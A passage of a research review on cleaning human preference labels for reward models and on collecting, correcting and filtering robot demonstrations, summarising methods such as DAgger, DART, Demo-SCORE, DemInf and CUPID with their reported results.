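| Training annotators | Learners with different assumptions | Learned reward functions | Good even with a mismatched assumption |
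| Yes-or-no checklists | No comparison group | Label agreement | About 89% |
| Dropping widely spread pairs | Keeping them | Reward-model accuracy | 93.7 against 92.7 |
| Reliability weighting | Simple vote | Final model, AI judge | Better in 12 of 12 cases on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Dropping pairs with small gaps | Training without the filter | Final model, AI judge | Better |
| Choosing pairs with small predicted gaps | Other selection rules | Final model, simulated labels | Better |
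| AI labels with human review | Fully human labels | Accuracy of trained models | Nearly equal in 4 of 6 datasets |

### Whether cleaning removes minority views

Most of these methods treat disagreement as error, but some of it reflects real differences in preference. If 20% of people prefer a different kind of answer, their choice becomes the label 20% of the time when one person labels each comparison, 10% when a majority of three decides, and 6% when a majority of five decides. Reliability scores can reduce this share further, because a person who consistently disagrees with the others looks unreliable. Cao and colleagues openly accept this, describing such disagreements as "functionally equivalent to noise" for an algorithm designed to find a single shared preference.

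Filtering is easiest to defend when annotators have no real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that combining votes assumes there is a true signal to recover, and that this assumption holds better for some tasks and people than for others. More votes won't create a consensus between people who want different things. In simulated image labelling, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) found that agreement improved little beyond six to eight annotators, and stayed low when the annotators were split into opposing camps of similar size. A method that filters out label errors also lost performance when Yuan and colleagues increased the number of annotators, because much of the variation in the labels was not error.

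A team can answer this objection by keeping contested pairs and modeling them as contested. It can train on the share of votes for each answer, or have the reward model predict a spread of opinion as well as an average. Predicting a spread works only moderately well so far, since the models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained to do it detected contested pairs only somewhat better than chance. Collecting many votes on every pair is also too expensive for some teams. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests using patterns in existing data to find the items on which particular groups are likely to differ, and collecting the extra labels there.

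Once a team has paid for individual votes, keeping them costs almost nothing. If each vote is stored with an anonymous annotator number, later researchers can distinguish careless annotators from those who consistently hold a minority view, which they cannot do from the majority verdicts alone.

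## Which ways of collecting demonstrations help

Teams can deal with flawed demonstrations at three stages. Before recording, they can get demonstrators to do the task the same way. During recording, they can make sure the data include recoveries from mistakes, and afterwards they can discard bad recordings. All three approaches have raised success rates on real robots, mostly in tests with fewer than 250 demonstrations of one task. Researchers rarely checked in those tests whether recording more demonstrations would have worked as well.

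### Getting people to do the task the same way

New demonstrators often do a task differently from earlier ones unless someone shows them the existing style. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which only a third of people gave compatible demonstrations without videos or instructions for each step. In the paper's own simulations, a policy trained on 50 demonstrations from one skilled operator fitted a square nut on a peg 39% of the time. Adding 50 more from the same person raised the success rate to 54%, while instead adding 50 from the least compatible operator lowered it to 27%.

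They built a system that guides newcomers as they record. It uses five policies trained on the first operator's demonstrations. For each moment of a new demonstration, let d be the difference between the person's movement and the predicted one, and let novelty be the spread among the five predictions. Then

compatibility = 1 − min(d²/λ, 1) if novelty is below a threshold η, and 1 otherwise

A movement therefore counts as incompatible only where the five policies agree and the newcomer does something else. In unfamiliar situations, any movement is acceptable. The researchers chose λ and η using a few demonstrations they already knew to be compatible or incompatible.

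The newcomer practises three times, watches five examples of the first operator's style, and starts recording. An indicator shows green for compatible movements and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of the movements have a compatibility of zero, the system rejects the recording and replays the three worst stretches alongside a similar demonstration by the first operator.

In the real-robot test, an arm had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The first operator recorded 15 demonstrations, and four other people each added five without guidance and then five with guidance. The table also gives the results of two simulated tasks.

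| Task | First operator only | Unguided additions | Unguided additions, filtered | Guided additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a round nut on a peg (simulated) | 13% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Put a hammer in a drawer (simulated) | 25% | 21% | 22% | 32% |
| Slide an egg onto a plate (real) | 60% | 30% | Not tested | 85% |

Unguided demonstrations made the robot worse at all three tasks. For example, the first operator had tilted the pan forward, but some people tilted it sideways, and the resulting policy mixed the two movements and failed. Filtering out the incompatible movements afterwards hardly helped.

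Some of the gain from guidance may come from practice, because everyone in the egg and hammer tests recorded without guidance first. The nut test avoided this problem by randomly assigning 16 people to record either with or without guidance, and its gain was small. Ten more demonstrations from the first operator raised success on that task from 13% to 27%, far more than ten guided demonstrations from a newcomer did. Guidance therefore makes most sense when the first operator cannot record more demonstrations.

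Guidance also makes the first operator's style the standard. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to prepare breakfast from someone who pours the cereal before the milk. The system would steer everyone else toward that order, even people who strongly prefer to pour the milk first.

### Correcting the robot where it goes wrong

Errors compound when a robot reaches situations that no demonstration covers. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed collecting data in those situations. In their method, DAgger, engineers train a policy on ordinary demonstrations and let it run. A person then labels each situation the robot reached with the action they would have taken. The engineers add these labels to the data, retrain the policy, and repeat. For certain simple models, the loss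 then grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

However, people may find it hard to label the right action when they are not carrying it out. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, had ten people teach a robot to push one object away from a group. With 60 trajectories, the robot succeeded 60% of the time when people had steered it, but 40% when they had labelled its runs afterwards. Those who labelled runs never saw what their suggested movements would have done. They also had to judge situations that the robot had reached only through earlier mistakes, where the right movement was often more complicated.

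In simulation, the same researchers replaced 30% of a computed supervisor's labels with random actions. DAgger and ordinary demonstrations both still matched the supervisor's performance, though they needed more data. The participants' errors may have been harder to average out, because people who misjudge how an object will slide are likely to keep making the same mistake.

The original DAgger tosses a weighted coin at each step of the robot's run to decide whether to carry out the person's action or the policy's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this makes the controls seem to lag, which can lead people to overcorrect. In their version, the person watches the policy, takes over when it gets into danger, and keeps full control until the system is safe again. Only these recoveries go into the data.

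Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. All the methods started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 recorded actions, and each of five rounds added at most 2,000 more. In simulation, the human-operated version left the road and hit other cars less often than either standard DAgger or behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning received at least as much new data, so the gain came from collecting data where the policy had gone wrong.

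Standard DAgger became unstable in later rounds of this test. By the fifth, the coin flip selected the driver's action only 44% of the time, and the researchers suspect the apparent lag made the driver's labels worse. They also report that the human-operated version did better than both other methods with a real car driving among simulated obstacles, but it only works if the person can recognise danger and react in time.

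### Disturbing the demonstrator

A team can also record recoveries without letting an unfinished policy control the robot. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, add noise to the demonstrator's commands, so that the person has to keep correcting the robot. The procedure has five steps:

1. A person records some ordinary demonstrations, and engineers train a first policy on them.
2. The engineers compare this policy's commands with the person's in the same situations. If the policy makes larger errors sideways than forwards, the noise will also be stronger sideways.
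3. They scale the noise up, because the finished robot will probably drift further than this comparison suggests.
4. The person records more demonstrations while the computer adds the noise.
5. The engineers train the final policy on both sets.

In the main test, a robot had to push groceries aside to reach a mustard bottle. Four people with experience in robotics each recorded ten ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more under each condition. Policies trained on 40 ordinary demonstrations succeeded 49% of the time, while those trained on ten ordinary demonstrations and 30 with added noise succeeded 79% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives the relative increase, 62%.) With the target noise level doubled, the success rate was 72%, perhaps because the demonstrators found the stronger noise harder to cope with, but a seven-point difference could easily be chance.

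Adding disturbances is also safer than running a partly trained policy. When a simulated humanoid learned to walk, DART's noise lowered the reward earned during data collection by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the supervisor.

Researchers disagree about whether the noise needs such careful design. Laskey, Lee and colleagues found that noise of equal strength in every direction worked poorly in simulation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues found that it worked about as well as DAgger and DART on a simulated running robot, even though they collected all the data in one go. Different noise levels may explain the disagreement. The DART experiments used a standard deviation of 1 for each command, while Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues describe a change of about 0.4 in each command, on a scale from −1 to 1, as sizeable. Their demonstrators were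 trained policies, so their results do not show how much noise a person can handle.

Their work also gives two practical rules. The first is to record the command the demonstrator intended, before the computer adds noise. In their simulation, training on the disturbed commands gave very poor results at high noise levels, while training on the intended ones improved performance. The second is to include some undisturbed demonstrations, because a robot that learns only from disturbed ones may have too little data on the normal path. The exact mix of the two hardly mattered once there were enough disturbed demonstrations.

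### Scoring finished demonstrations

Three methods score demonstrations so that teams can discard the worst ones, even if every demonstration completed the task. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) introduces Demo-SCORE, *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) introduces DemInf, and *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method of that name.

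| Method | What the score measures | Test runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Demo-SCORE | Resemblance to the successful runs of a policy trained on all the data | Yes, including successes and failures |
| DemInf | How well the robot's situation predicts the person's action | No |
| CUPID | The demonstration's estimated effect on the policy's success | Yes |

Demo-SCORE works as follows:

1. Engineers train a policy on all the demonstrations, saving copies at several points during training.
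2. They run each copy on the task and mark each run as a success or a failure.
3. For every copy except the last, they train a small classifier to predict from the robot's position whether a moment comes from a successful run. They keep the classifier that makes the best predictions on the last copy's runs.
4. They average this classifier's predictions over each demonstration and discard those below a threshold.
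5. They train a new policy on the rest.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a real two-armed ALOHA robot. In four tasks with 40 to 120 demonstrations each, filtering raised the success rate by 15 to 40 percentage points, measured over 30 runs per policy. In a fifth task, the robot had to take a cup, fill it with jellybeans and deliver it. Filtering the 224 demonstrations for this task, 124 of which came from a crowd of volunteers, raised the success rate from 0% to 20%.

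Demo-SCORE can find problems that people may overlook. Some demonstrators picked up a marker pen by the edge of its cap, which worked for them but often failed when the robot copied it. The method removed these demonstrations.

DemInf needs no test runs because it uses only the recordings. Its score estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the mutual information between situations S and actions A,

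I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

where H(A) is the variety of actions overall and H(A|S) is the variety that remains once the situation is known. Suppose people move left half the time and right half the time, so H(A) is one bit. If the position of the object always determines the direction, H(A|S) is zero and the information is one bit. If people choose either direction at random wherever the object is, the information is zero. To estimate this quantity from a small dataset, Hejna and colleagues compress the images and movements into short lists of numbers and measure the distances between neighbouring examples.

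CUPID estimates how the success rate would change if training gave a demonstration slightly more weight. For a demonstration ξ and test runs τ, the score is proportional to

average over τ of R(τ) · (sum of the effects of ξ on the actions in τ)

where R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The effect on an action is the estimated change in its log-probability when ξ gets more weight, which the researchers calculate from the policy's gradients without retraining. If a demonstration encouraged the actions in one successful run and two failed ones equally, its score is negative.

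Agia and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that had to pull a book from a shelf. The right direction to pull depended on whether another book lay on top, but in the training data it also tended to match a particular background colour. The policy trained on all the data often relied on the colour and succeeded 44% of the time. Filtering the data with CUPID, based on 25 test runs, raised the success rate to 84%.

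### When filtering removes useful variety

Less predictable demonstrations are sometimes more useful. In another of Agia and colleagues' tests, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and the rest showed it being picked up and moved first. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable. A policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and always failed. DemInf gave lower scores to the more varied pick-up demonstrations, so the policy trained on its selection still relied on sliding. The robot succeeded 84% to 88% of the time when its policy was trained on CUPID's selection.

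This comparison favours CUPID because its test runs used the altered bin, while DemInf received no information about the change. It still shows the risk of discarding a less common strategy before knowing which conditions the robot will face. CUPID has a similar weakness, since it selects for whatever works in its own test runs.

Long pauses can also wrongly raise a demonstration's DemInf score, because a robot that stands still is easy to predict. Grasping an object is essential but hard to predict, so Hejna and colleagues score whole demonstrations instead of removing individual moments.

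Sometimes few demonstrations are worth removing. When Agia and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on robomimic's square-nut task, removing almost any of the mixed-quality demonstrations made the policy worse. Hejna and colleagues got better results on this task by filtering with DemInf than by using the full dataset, but they used a simpler policy and started with more demonstrations. Whether a demonstration is harmful may depend on the policy that learns from it, as with the clumsy operators in Mandlekar and colleagues' experiments.

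Human ratings of quality are an imperfect guide too. On the robomimic tasks, DemInf kept the demonstrations from the operators rated most skilled, but policies trained on CUPID's selections did as well as or better than those trained on DemInf's.

### Filtering compared with recording more

To separate the effects of quality and quantity, Hejna and colleagues trained policies on the half of the data that DemInf rated best, a random half, and all of it. In two real robot tasks with 60 and 80 demonstrations, half of them deliberately poor, policies trained on DemInf's half did better than those trained on the random half. On the harder task, putting a pen in a cup, the policy trained on all the data did slightly better than the one trained on DemInf's half. The robot apparently still learned something useful from the poor demonstrations, perhaps how to interpret the camera images, but with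 only 15 test runs per policy, such a small difference could also be chance.

Chen and colleagues compared removing demonstrations with adding the robot's own successful runs to the data. On a simulated square-peg task, the policy trained on all the demonstrations succeeded 80% of the time. Adding successful runs raised this to 88%, while removing demonstrations with the Demo-SCORE filter raised it to 94%. Most of the study's datasets mixed human demonstrations with scripted ones that used a less reliable grasp, so the less reliable demonstrations followed a clear pattern that the filter could detect.

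Neither comparison tests filtering against collecting new human demonstrations, the choice many teams face. Demo-SCORE's test runs also take time. For the task of putting a spoon in a rack, Chen and colleagues ran the robot 125 times to filter 40 demonstrations. In simulation, ten runs per saved copy worked almost as well as 100, so a team could use fewer runs.

CUPID can also help a team choose which new demonstrations to add. In a real knot-tying task, it improved the policy both by filtering the existing data and by selecting the demonstrations most likely to help from a larger pool. The team still has to record that pool first.

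### Large robot datasets

The largest dataset in these three filtering studies had 1,000 demonstrations, 700 of which came from a trained policy. Robot-learning groups now train on far larger collections, such as DROID, which contains 76,000 demonstrations from 13 institutions. Hejna and colleagues report that OpenVLA's developers gave DROID much less weight when training their general-purpose robot model because it made the model perform worse. They suggest that the operators may have had too little supervision, which would have made the data too varied, but the cause is not established.

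Filtering at this scale is harder. CUPID takes about as much computation as training the policy, and it scores each demonstration separately, so its scores may not reflect how demonstrations complement or duplicate each other. Agia and colleagues suggest using small policies trained on single tasks to select data for larger models. They tried this with π0, a general-purpose robot model already trained on a large and varied dataset. In the knot-tying and recycling-bin tasks, π0 performed better after further training on the selected demonstrations than on all of them, so its earlier training had not stopped poor demonstrations from hurting its performance.

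Chen and colleagues credit π0's developers with showing that manually selecting data can help. They recommend using their own automatic filter only in the final stage of training, when the aim is to do a particular task reliably. They advise against filtering earlier, when a wide range of examples may be more useful, because it narrows the range of situations in the training data.
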